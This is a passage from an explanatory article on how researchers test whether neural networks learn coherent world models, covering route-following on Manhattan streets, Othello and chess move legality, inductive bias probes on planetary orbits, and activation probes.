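| None (untrained model) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True street network | 1.00 | n/a | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

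All three trained models did very well on the older tests. On the new ones, only the random-walk model could tell different states apart, and half the time even that model treated histories that led to the same state differently. Its compression score was 100% when the researchers checked only the next turn, so these failures appeared only in longer continuations.

The scores depend heavily on the threshold. For the random-walk model, compression was 0.16 with a threshold of 10%, 0.79 with 0.01% and 0.99 with 0.0001%. But at the lowest threshold, the model accepted so many wrong turns that its distinction recall dropped to 0.11. At 0.01%, recall was still 0.97, and the model looked considerably better than in the main table. No threshold gave any of the models good scores on all three measures, though the random-walk model came fairly close.

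The researchers also drew the map that each model's routes implied. They asked for directions between 6,400 random pairs of points and used real streets wherever these fitted the directions. When a direction matched no real street, their program added a false street up to half a mile long, choosing the one that made the largest number of later directions work. The random-walk model's map still contained many impossible streets. To check whether occasional random errors could have caused this, the researchers took correct routes and changed directions at random, at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

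Finally, they replaced some of the models' turns with other legal turns, always leaving a way to reach the destination. These detours were either random or adversarial. In an adversarial detour, the replacement was the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes and detours | 0% of turns replaced | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
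|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths, adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths, random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths, adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks, random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Random walks, adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

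Replacing one turn in a hundred was enough to ruin about a third or more of the routes from both shortest-path models.

### Why random walks taught more

The random-walk model had the most routes to learn from, but the quantity of data doesn't fully explain the differences in compression scores. The noisy-shortest-path model was the same size and did more training in total, going through its 1.7 billion tokens five times while the random-walk model went through its 4.7 billion once. The noisy-shortest-path model still had the worst compression score.

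The content of the routes is a better explanation. A driver taking the shortest way south rarely turns north. A model trained on such drives learns that turning north is improbable, but has little evidence about whether it is legal. In a random walk, every legal turn is equally likely, so a model can predict well only by learning which turns are legal. Random walks also reach the unusual situations that detours create.

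The distinction scores are a little unfair to the shortest-path models, which may reject a legal turn because it lengthens the route. A probability threshold can't distinguish such a turn from an illegal one. The detour test doesn't have this problem, since the model only has to produce one legal turn at a time, and both models' performance still collapsed.

The same pattern appeared in the board game Othello, where Vafa and colleagues tested two existing models. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and the one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. When they replaced 10% of moves at random, 5% of the championship-game model's games remained valid, compared with 97% of the synthetic-game model's. The synthetic-game model's results show that a trained network can pass these tests.

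However, a model trained on random data can learn which moves are valid without learning which ones lead to the goal, and a model trained on efficient solutions can do the reverse. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, to solve two kinds of planning puzzle. At a random point in each plan, they checked whether the model ranked every valid action above every invalid one, a test that needs no threshold. Models trained on random walks passed about 81% of the time, and models trained on efficient solutions about 9%. The researchers then moved from puzzles with three to five blocks to larger ones. With six blocks, the model trained on efficient solutions reached the goal 59% of the time, and the random-walk model never did. Its training walks were only two to five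 steps long and often doubled back. When the researchers prevented walks from returning to earlier states, the goal rate rose to 53%, but the model passed the ranking test only about 29% of the time.

### A wrong map or a lost position

The Manhattan tests reveal faults in a model's outputs, but several internal faults could produce the same outputs. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) re-examined the random-walk model and reached a different diagnosis from the original study. It found a highly accurate map inside the model and traced the failures to the model losing track of its position.

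Some of their evidence comes from the compression test. They took pairs of 12-turn routes that met at the same intersection and changed only the destination. Compression fell from 0.983 when the destination was one to four turns away to 0.167 when it was 61 to 99 turns away. Yet the model's internal activity identified the correct meeting point for both routes in 419 of 420 cases, so the score seems to depend mostly on how hard the rest of the trip is. Illegal turns rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand turns as the destination got farther away. At the higher rate, 30 continuations of 85 turns would contain about 23 illegal turns, and a single disagreement is enough to fail the test.

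The model was also tested under unfamiliar conditions. The trips used to draw the map had a median distance of 32 turns from start to destination, compared with 9 in the training data, because random walks wander. More than half of the illegal outcomes occurred after at least 60 turns, with at least 20 still to go. Such cases made up 5.4% of the test and 0.1% of ordinary routes.

The original noise control doesn't rule this explanation out, because it changed individual directions and left the rest of each route correct, whereas a model that has lost track of its position may keep giving directions for somewhere else. The outputs are still unreliable under this explanation. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated the adversarial test with 75% detours, the model succeeded 63% of the time. But the explanation affects the choice of fix, since a developer who thinks the map is wrong might collect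 more data about streets, while one who knows that the model loses track of its position would train it on longer trips.

Some of the original weakness also came from too little training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained a standard model on the random walks for six passes instead of one in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025). Its compression score was 0.65, and 85% of its routes stayed valid with 75% random detours. When they also trained a model to predict its own next internal state, the figures were 0.71 and 95%. Another variant, trained to predict several future tokens jointly, scored 0.32 for compression but kept 87% of its routes valid with detours. A low compression score is therefore a reason to test a model under harder conditions, but it doesn't by itself show that the model will fail there.

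### Logic puzzles with language models

The taxi and Othello models were small networks, each built for one task. Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general-purpose language models from 2023 and 2024 on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. In these puzzles, a state is the set of seating arrangements that fit all the statements so far, and a new statement is valid if at least one of those arrangements also fits it.

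GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the seating, but its compression score was only 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. The 110-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5 had the best compression score, 0.53, and the other models' scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.35. No model's distinction recall exceeded 0.57.

These scores are easy to overinterpret. The researchers couldn't see the models' token probabilities, so they asked the models in words whether each statement was possible, and let them reason before answering. A state failed the compression test if the model's two answers differed for any of five statements. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent. Its two answers about a statement will agree 82% of the time, and all five pairs will agree only about 37% of the time ($0.82^5$). A score of 0.37 could therefore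 come from a model that misunderstands the puzzle or from one that understands it well but makes occasional mistakes.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this test with the leading models of 2025 or 2026, which are far better at reasoning. The results are therefore best read as describing earlier models, whose success on complete puzzles was weak evidence that they could handle incomplete ones.

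### Searching for an illegal move in chess

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by asking for less. They test only soundness. Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal moves after a sequence $s$, and $m(s)$ the move that the model actually plays. The model is sound if

$$m(s) \in W(s)$$

for every valid sequence $s$ that leaves at least one legal move. A sound model can ignore some legal moves, as long as it never plays an illegal one. The researchers chose this weaker standard partly because of theoretical results. No method can guarantee learning a complete set of valid sequences from examples alone, even when a finite automaton describes it, but learning to produce only valid ones is possible under reasonable assumptions. The rules also don't have to fit into a finite automaton, since the test needs only a program that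 lists the legal moves.

One counterexample disproves soundness, so they built an opponent that looks for one. It plays White and always moves legally. For each of its legal moves $a$, it checks how much probability the model would give to the likeliest illegal reply $b$, and it plays the move for which this is highest:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \; \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa)$$

Here $M(b \mid sa)$ is the probability the model assigns to $b$ after the sequence $s$ followed by $a$. The attack succeeds if the model ever responds with an illegal move or wrongly indicates that the game is over.

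The researchers trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, using six collections of games and four training objectives. The standard objective was to predict the next token of a recorded game. An alternative was to spread probability evenly over all legal options. The other two also required the model to report the board position, but this addition made almost no difference to soundness.

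For each model, 1,000 games started from ten-move openings in its training data. The table shows results for a variant of the attack that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of using only the most likely one.

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games: next token | Legal moves in ordinary games: all legal options | Games the attack won: next token | Games the attack won: all legal options |
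|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.39% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 98.62% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 99.85% | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 96.71% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 million by the Stockfish engine | 99.77% | 99.91% | 64.4% | 98.5% |
| 16 million human, from Lichess | 99.85% | 99.98% | 48.1% | 95.1% |

None of the 24 models was sound. The model with the best record in ordinary games, where 99.98% of its moves were legal, broke the rules in 95% of the games against this opponent. The overall result also held for 24 more models with a newer, LLaMA-style architecture, and when models chose among their four most likely tokens instead of always playing the top one.

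Under the standard objective, the Lichess model resisted the original attack fairly well only when games started from familiar openings. The attack succeeded in about 39% of those games, compared with 97% for the model trained on 10 million random games. When Balogh and Jelasity started games with random legal moves instead, the success rate against the Lichess model rose to 67% after 20 such moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. Even an opponent playing at random made the model break the rules in half of the games after 60 random opening moves, up from 11% after familiar openings.

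The researchers' explanation is that training on human games leads a model to give high probability to a few good moves. Its play then keeps returning to familiar kinds of position, where those moves are usually legal. The model appeared to know the rules partly because its play stayed close to positions that were common in its training data.

### What the chess comparison says about training

Training on more games made models sounder, regardless of the kind of game or training objective. Training on random games had mixed effects. It gave chess models a more accurate overall picture of which moves were legal, as in Manhattan, but also made them easier to push into an illegal move. A model of random play spreads its probability over many legal moves, so an illegal move can more easily become the most likely. A model of human play may identify fewer of the legal moves but strongly favor one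 of them. Even after 60 unfamiliar moves, the attack succeeded less often against the Lichess model than it did against the largest random-game model from familiar openings.

The two objectives are also difficult to rank by success rates alone. Training on all legal options seems to make the attack more successful on Stockfish and Lichess games. But many of these models became extremely unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest training games, and longer games give them more chances to fail. Among models trained on 10 million random games, the original attack succeeded in nearly every game under both objectives, but the games lasted an average of 81 moves beyond the opening for models trained on all legal options and 52 for those trained only on the next token. That supports the researchers' view that training on all legal options teaches the rules better, at least up to the length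 of the training games.

The kind of mistake also matters, because a developer would probably repair illegal moves and false endings differently. For the standard model trained on 10 million random games, the original attack caused an illegal move in 45% of games and a false ending in 50%. Among the illegal moves made with a piece the model actually had, models trained on random games mostly went wrong with the king, while standard models trained on large collections of human or engine games mostly went wrong with pawns.

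### Choosing a test

An average over ordinary cases is the right measure of how often a model will fail in routine use. The Lichess model with the standard objective made 99.85% legal moves in ordinary games. If its errors were independent, about 5% of games in which it made 35 moves would contain an illegal one. That might be acceptable in a casual chess program that can ask the model to try again. But the estimate only applies to positions like those in the sample. It would have been misleading even for games the model played against itself, because it broke the rules in 43% of them.

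Compression and distinction are more useful when someone wants to rely on the model's representation of a whole domain, for example to extract a map from it. A tester should report both at several thresholds, and separately for short and long continuations, because the choice of threshold or length can change the score from very bad to nearly perfect. Detours are a good test to run alongside them because they need no threshold and measure something a user would notice.

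A search for counterexamples makes sense when one illegal output could do serious harm, or when someone may try to provoke it. Its success rate doesn't predict how often the model will fail in ordinary use, because real opponents don't choose moves to provoke illegal outputs. A failed search doesn't prove that the model is sound. When Balogh and Jelasity used adversarial detours against the standard Lichess model, they won only about 7% of the games, so a tester who stopped there would have missed most of the failures that their stronger attack found. The stronger attack is slower. Against the standard model trained on 10 million random games, it took about 29 seconds per game on a high-end processor, while adversarial detours took 1.5 seconds.

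All of these tests need a program that can determine what is legal, and most need access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their leading models. The strongest results come from networks with at most 1.5 billion parameters trained on a single domain, so they don't show how common such faults are in large general models. A model that follows the rules perfectly in its original task may still rely on different rules when it learns a new task.

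## Testing which theory a model falls back on when it learns a new task

Comparing a finished model's outputs with known rules tests it on the task it was trained for. But people mostly adapt foundation models to other tasks, and good answers on the original task don't show how a model will handle those. For example, a model could predict orbits well using either Kepler's or Newton's theory, but only Newton's would let it calculate the force on a planet.

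In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues look for this kind of difference. They give a model a little data about many new tasks and examine how it fills in the rest.

### Why a learner needs a bias

In a smaller version of the frog example, there are only two lily pads and the frog starts on the left one. A learner hears the frog's calls and has to say whether the frog has ended up in the shade (1) or the sun (0). It has seen the right answers for some sequences of calls and must guess the answers for two more. If the four possible pairs of answers (00, 01, 10 and 11) are equally likely, every method of guessing gets one of the two answers right on average.

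This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Roughly, if any function could have produced the data, no learning algorithm does better on average than any other. A learner can beat chance only if it favors some functions over others and the world follows the ones it favors. A learner's inductive bias is the set of functions it tends to settle on when several fit the limited data.

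A world model also favors some functions, since it rules out any that give different outputs for the same state. In the pond, shade depends on the pad. "Stay" and "right, left" both leave the frog on the first pad, so they must get the same answer. If a foundation model has learned the layout of the pond, it should tend to learn functions that give the same output for the same pad, even for a task unrelated to predicting the next call.

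### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe. It has four steps:

1. Postulate a world model, with its states and its mapping $\phi$ from inputs to states.
2. Generate many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state, so that $y = g(\phi(x))$ for some function $g$. With a finite list of states, the researchers give each state a 0 or 1 at random.
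3. Fit a fresh copy of the foundation model to each dataset $D$. This produces a prediction function $\hat m_D$.
4. Compare the predictions of all these functions on inputs outside the datasets.

The last step checks whether the model's predictions have the structure that the postulated world model requires. It doesn't measure accuracy, because when a small dataset has no information about some states, several different predictions for them can be equally correct.

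For 0-or-1 outputs, two scores measure this. The inductive bias toward respecting state, R-IB, is how often the model makes the same prediction for two inputs in the same state:

$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j)\} \mid \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\right]$$

The inductive bias toward distinguishing state, D-IB, is how often it makes different predictions for two inputs in different states:

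$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j)\} \mid \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the predictions match and 0 when they don't, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs of inputs and over datasets. The two scores resemble compression and distinction, but they apply to functions the model has just learned rather than to its original outputs.

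### Working the scores out by hand

In the two-pad pond, "stay" and "right, left" end on pad 1, while "right" and "stay, right" end on pad 2. There are four possible patterns of shade, and each one defines a dataset. Suppose a learner ignores the call "left". It then treats "right, left" as if the frog were still on pad 2, and makes these predictions:

| Which pads are in the shade | "stay" (pad 1) | "right, left" (pad 1) | "right" (pad 2) | "stay, right" (pad 2) |
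|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only pad 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only pad 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two pairs of histories share a state. The predictions for the pad 1 pair match in two of the four patterns, and those for the pad 2 pair always match, so R-IB is $(0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75$. The other four pairs have different states. Predictions match half the time for the two pairs that include "stay" and always match for the two that include "right, left". The average is 0.75, so D-IB is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$.

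Other learners would score as follows:

| Learner | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps track of the pad correctly | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ignores "left" | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Always predicts 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses at random for every history | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Even the perfect learner has a D-IB of 0.5, because two pads get the same label half the time by chance. The researchers therefore rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect. The table also shows that neither score is enough alone, since a learner that always gives the same answer gets a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses at random gets the same D-IB as the perfect learner.

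### When states vary continuously

Planets need a more general version of the probe, because their positions and speeds vary continuously and two orbits almost never share exactly the same state. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace "same prediction" with extrapolative predictability, which measures how well the model's prediction for one input forecasts its prediction for another:

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}_D\left[\ell\left(h(\hat m_D(x_i)),\, \hat m_D(x_j)\right)\right]$$

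The loss $\ell$ measures how far apart two values are, and $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of functions that may convert one prediction into the other. In the orbit experiment, the loss is the squared difference and no conversion is allowed. Suppose that after training on three datasets, a model predicts 2, 5 and 1 for one orbit and 2, 4 and 3 for another. The squared differences are 0, 1 and 4. The predictability is the negative of their average, $-5/3$, and can be at most 0.

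This number means little without something to compare it with. The researchers compare it with an oracle, a learner that receives the true state and picks the best-fitting function from a set $\mathcal{G}$ of allowed ones:

$$g_D = \underset{g \in \mathcal{G}}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell\left(y_k,\, g(\phi(x_k))\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples in $D$, and the oracle's prediction for any input $x$ is $g_D(\phi(x))$. The researchers compute the oracle's predictability, $I^*$, for the same pairs of inputs. Then they group the pairs by $I^*$ and average the model's own predictability in each group:

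$$\text{IB}(B) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{(i,j) \in B} \hat I(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $B$ is one group of pairs, and $|B|$ is the number of pairs in it. If the model extrapolates as the oracle does, its average in each group will match the oracle's, and a plot of the model's averages against the oracle's will be a 45-degree line.

### Planets without gravity

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and their star every week or every six months. They used these data, 20 billion tokens in total, to train a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) with 109 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its squared error when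 predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating each planet's last position.

In Newton's theory, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a linear function of this state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each one. The results were far from the 45-degree line. The model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar ones.

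They then tried a quantity that every physics student learns to calculate. The gravitational force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a star of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the transformer predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems, plus two observations from each of 1,000 test systems. They ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. The true law never appeared:

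| Sample | Formula that best fit the model's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | $F \propto \frac{r}{1 + m_2 r} \cdot \left(1.45 + \sin\left(1 / \sin(r - 0.24)\right)\right)$ |
| 2 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$ |
| 3 | $F \propto \cos\left(\sin\left(\frac{0.48}{m_1}\right)\right)$ |
| 4 | $F \propto \sin\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
| 5 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

An oracle that averaged the forces of the two most similar known states passed the same test. The search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search works when the predictions follow a law.

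Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This goes a little too far. They call the samples "galaxies", but each is a random draw of 1,000 predictions from the same test set. If no short formula fits the predictions well, a search for one will probably find a different bad formula for each sample, even if the model is doing the same thing throughout. The five formulas are good evidence that the fine-tuned model doesn't follow Newton's law, but they are weak evidence of what it does follow.

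### Do larger models fall back on physics?

Unlike the orbit transformer, large language models are trained on many physics textbooks, so Vafa and colleagues ran a small experiment with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the data in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the true strength of the force at ten of them. The researchers told the models that the planet was orbiting a star, but not that the ten numbers were forces, and asked for the values at the other positions.

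Most of the predictions were poor. The best-fitting formula was $F \propto m_1$ for o3 and Gemini, and $F \propto 1/(m_2 - 0.50)$ for Claude, so neither formula included distance. But there were only five systems, and the masses stay the same within each one. A formula containing only a mass can therefore account for most of the differences between systems, even if the model's predictions also depended somewhat on distance. The experiment suggests that models which can state Newton's law don't always apply it to unlabeled numbers. It doesn't show how they would do if they were told the numbers were forces.

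In *NewtPhys*, Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026) placed scanned objects in realistic 3D scenes, simulated their falls and collisions, and generated 141,000 multiple-choice questions about the results. They tested 54 open-weight vision-language models (which take both images and text), along with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1. The last two did best overall. Most families' largest models scored about 25–35% across question types, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

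Cavada and colleagues hid the object that each question was about, such as a board game whose mass the model had to estimate, and 12 of 31 models scored higher. These models apparently got little from seeing the object and may have answered from its name, since the words "board game" are enough to guess a reasonable mass. Scores on eight popular common-sense benchmarks correlated only weakly with scores on mechanics (0.36, compared with 0.72 for spatial reasoning). However, *NewtPhys* grades answers to fixed questions and doesn't fit models to new tasks, so it can reveal weak physics but not which theory a model would fall back on.

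### Lily pads and Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two domains with a finite list of states: the frog's row of two to five pads, and Othello, where the state is the board. They tested five kinds of network: the transformer, two older designs that read a sequence one step at a time (RNN and LSTM), and two newer ones (Mamba and Mamba-2). After training, nearly all of the moves the networks rated most likely were legal (100% for five pads and over 99% for Othello).

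Peter Chang, one of the researchers, told MIT that with two or three pads the models had "a pretty good inductive bias toward the actual state". The bias weakened as the number of pads grew. The table gives the scores for five pads and for Othello. In each cell, the left number is for a network that started the new tasks with random weights, and the right number is for one that had already learned to predict moves.

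| Network | Five pads, R-IB | Five pads, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

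On the pads, learning to predict moves clearly helped, though the transformer still had the lowest scores of the five networks afterward. In Othello, the same training made every network worse at distinguishing different boards, but made four of the five better at treating identical boards alike. The untrained RNN's D-IB of 0.99 isn't impressive, because its R-IB was only 0.23 and a network with nearly random predictions would get similar scores.

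Two random Othello openings that lead to the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a model could seem to recognize boards just by checking which moves had occurred. To prevent this, the researchers made the test harder by using 210 ten-move openings that were all reorderings of one another.

### Does the score predict performance on new tasks?

If the probe is useful, models with better scores should also do better when someone adapts them to real tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello networks to answer three questions about the board: which color has more pieces, whether black has more pieces in the top or the bottom half, and whether black has more pieces along the edge. They summarized each network's probe scores as

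$$\frac{\text{R-IB}}{1 - \text{D-IB}}$$

and found correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy on the three tasks. They conclude that models with better probe scores transfer better.

The published numbers don't support this conclusion. The researchers reported the correlations without their signs, and recalculating them from the published scores shows that all three are negative, meaning that networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse. This is largely because of the untrained RNN. Its D-IB is so close to 1 that its ratio is about 23, while no other network's exceeds 5, and it had the lowest accuracy on two of the tasks and nearly the lowest on the third. But the correlations are also negative among just the five networks that had learned to predict moves.

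Learning to predict moves improved accuracy for every network on every task. On the question of which color has more pieces, the transformer's accuracy rose from 75% to 96%, although neither of its probe scores improved. So the networks had learned something useful about the board that the probe missed, possibly because the probe used only one narrow set of openings while the tasks covered whole games. Until someone shows that models with higher probe scores do better on new tasks, a low score is a reason to test a model on the new task but shouldn't be used to predict its accuracy.

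### Grouping states by their legal moves

If these networks don't fall back on the true state, they may use something simpler. Vafa and colleagues guessed that it was the set of legal next moves, since the original training rewards that most directly. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same moves, and in a row of five pads, the three middle pads all allow "left", "right" and "stay".

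To check this, they defined a next-token coarsening $q$, which merges states that have the same legal next tokens. They then split D-IB into two parts. $\text{D-IB}_{q=}$ covers pairs of inputs whose states differ but allow the same next tokens, and $\text{D-IB}_{q\neq}$ covers pairs whose states allow different ones. A model that relies on legal next tokens should have a lower $\text{D-IB}_{q=}$ than $\text{D-IB}_{q\neq}$, because it doesn't distinguish between states that allow the same next tokens.

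All five networks showed this pattern in both domains. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 on boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on boards with different ones, and Mamba scored 0.49 and 0.73. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned networks to draw the whole board. The networks often drew it wrong, but their wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones.

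This is the study's best clue about what the networks learned, but it is only a partial explanation. A network that used only legal moves would have a $\text{D-IB}_{q=}$ of 0, and the lowest score in Othello was 0.46. On the pads, a network that merely blurred neighboring pads would produce a similar gap, which is a simpler explanation. The three middle pads are an average of 1.3 pads apart, while pairs with different legal calls average 2.3. The board drawings are better evidence, since it's harder to see why mistakes would preserve the legal moves by accident.

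### Choices that can change the result

The probe can only test a theory that someone has already proposed, which the researchers list as a limitation. A low score is evidence against that theory, but it doesn't show what the model has learned instead. The researchers had to guess that legal moves mattered before they could test that idea, and they had no comparable candidate for the orbit model. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) later traced the orbit model's failure to design choices.

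How the state is described can also affect the score. R-IB and D-IB depend only on whether two inputs share a state, so how a network represents an Othello board internally doesn't matter. The continuous version depends on how far apart states are, which can change with the description. For example, a model that represented each orbit by its ellipse and the planet's place on it would have much of the information in Newton's state. But a simple function of Newton's state can be a complicated function of this representation, so the model might score badly despite having this information.

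The size of the datasets affects the scores even more clearly. With 10 examples per dataset, the Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36, so it seemed to treat different boards as the same. With 500 examples, the scores were 0.58 and 0.85, and it seemed to treat identical boards as different. All five networks shifted in the same direction. The number of training steps mattered much less, at least beyond 50. A single pair of scores therefore doesn't describe a model well, and comparisons between models make sense only for datasets of the same size.

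The oracle can make a task look easier than it is. In the orbit experiment, the oracle received the masses, while the transformer had to infer them from positions. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, $m_1$, but a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the positions contain almost no information about $m_1$. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two observations from each test system in the training data, so the model could learn the constant part of the force. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses. Its results were still poor. The formula that fit its predictions, $F \propto m_1 / e^r$, is wrong, but it rises with one of the masses and falls with distance, so it is closer to Newton's law than most of the formulas in the main experiment.

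The most serious objection is that fine-tuning changes the model it is supposed to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared full fine-tuning with a linear readout, which leaves the network unchanged and estimates the force as a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the readout's estimates correlated with the true force at 0.91. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. For a linear readout of the raw positions, the correlation was only 0.45, so the network had apparently computed something useful about force before fine-tuning damaged it. Symbolic regression on the readout's estimates also found a $1/r^2$ term, along with some terms that don't belong in Newton's law.

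Internò and colleagues partly blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. The network could therefore do well on those data without the features that matter elsewhere, and its internal record of speed and distance weakened. This explains the poor force predictions in our own solar system well, since it has only one star. It explains the five false laws less well, because that experiment included stars of many masses. The comparison may also favor the readout, which learned from the original, more varied training data in the study's other experiments. If it did so here too, some of its advantage comes from the data.

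Fine-tuning can also hide a failure. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues found that networks predicted the next state badly, and a readout of the total internal energy had an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, because the network learned the new task from the fine-tuning data. Someone who saw only the 18% error might have concluded that the original network already understood the explosion.

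The orbit results don't necessarily contradict each other, because a network can contain good information about force and still fail to use it when it learns a new task from a few examples. That failure matters to a developer who plans to fine-tune the model, even if the information is there. But the remedy may be a fine-tuning method that changes the model less, such as freezing most of its weights, rather than more training on orbits.

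## Reading the state a model tracks and checking that it uses it

Internò and colleagues used an activation probe to estimate gravitational force from the orbit network's internal activity. Probes can reveal things a network has computed that don't appear in its answers. Their results are also easy to misread, because a network can carry information that doesn't affect its output.

### Training and scoring a probe

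As a network processes a sequence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To train a probe, researchers run the network on many sequences whose true state they know and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a small predictor, the probe, to predict the state from these activations. The network doesn't change. The probe's score is its accuracy on examples not used in training.

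The best-known study of this kind, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any opposing discs caught in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, never the board, but its top-ranked move was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

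For each square, the simplest probe computes

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $x$ is the list of 512 activations at one layer, $W$ is a table of weights, and softmax turns three scores into probabilities for "black", "white" and "empty". Training adjusts $W$ to make the correct label more probable. This is a linear probe, because each score is a weighted sum. A nonlinear probe adds a step in the middle, which lets it respond to combinations of activations:

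$$p = \text{softmax}(W_1 \max(0,\, W_2 x))$$

The nonlinear probe classified 98.3% of squares correctly at the best layer, while always answering "empty" would be right 53% of the time. For a second network, which Li and colleagues trained on championship games, the best score was 90.6%, or about six wrong squares on an average board. This is the network that did badly in Vafa and colleagues' detour test.

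### How much of the work does the probe do?

The moves in a game determine the board position, so a powerful enough probe could replay the game from any activations that preserve the list of moves. Its accuracy would then show little about what the network had computed. A linear probe is too simple to replay the game, but it can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

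John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can achieve by itself. Suppose a probe reads each word's part of speech from a language model. For the control task, researchers give every word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. These labels are unrelated to anything the language model learned, so the probe has to memorize them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a linear probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 60% on the arbitrary labels, its selectivity is 35 points. If a nonlinear probe scores 97% and 92%, its selectivity is only 5 points, so its higher accuracy is weaker evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

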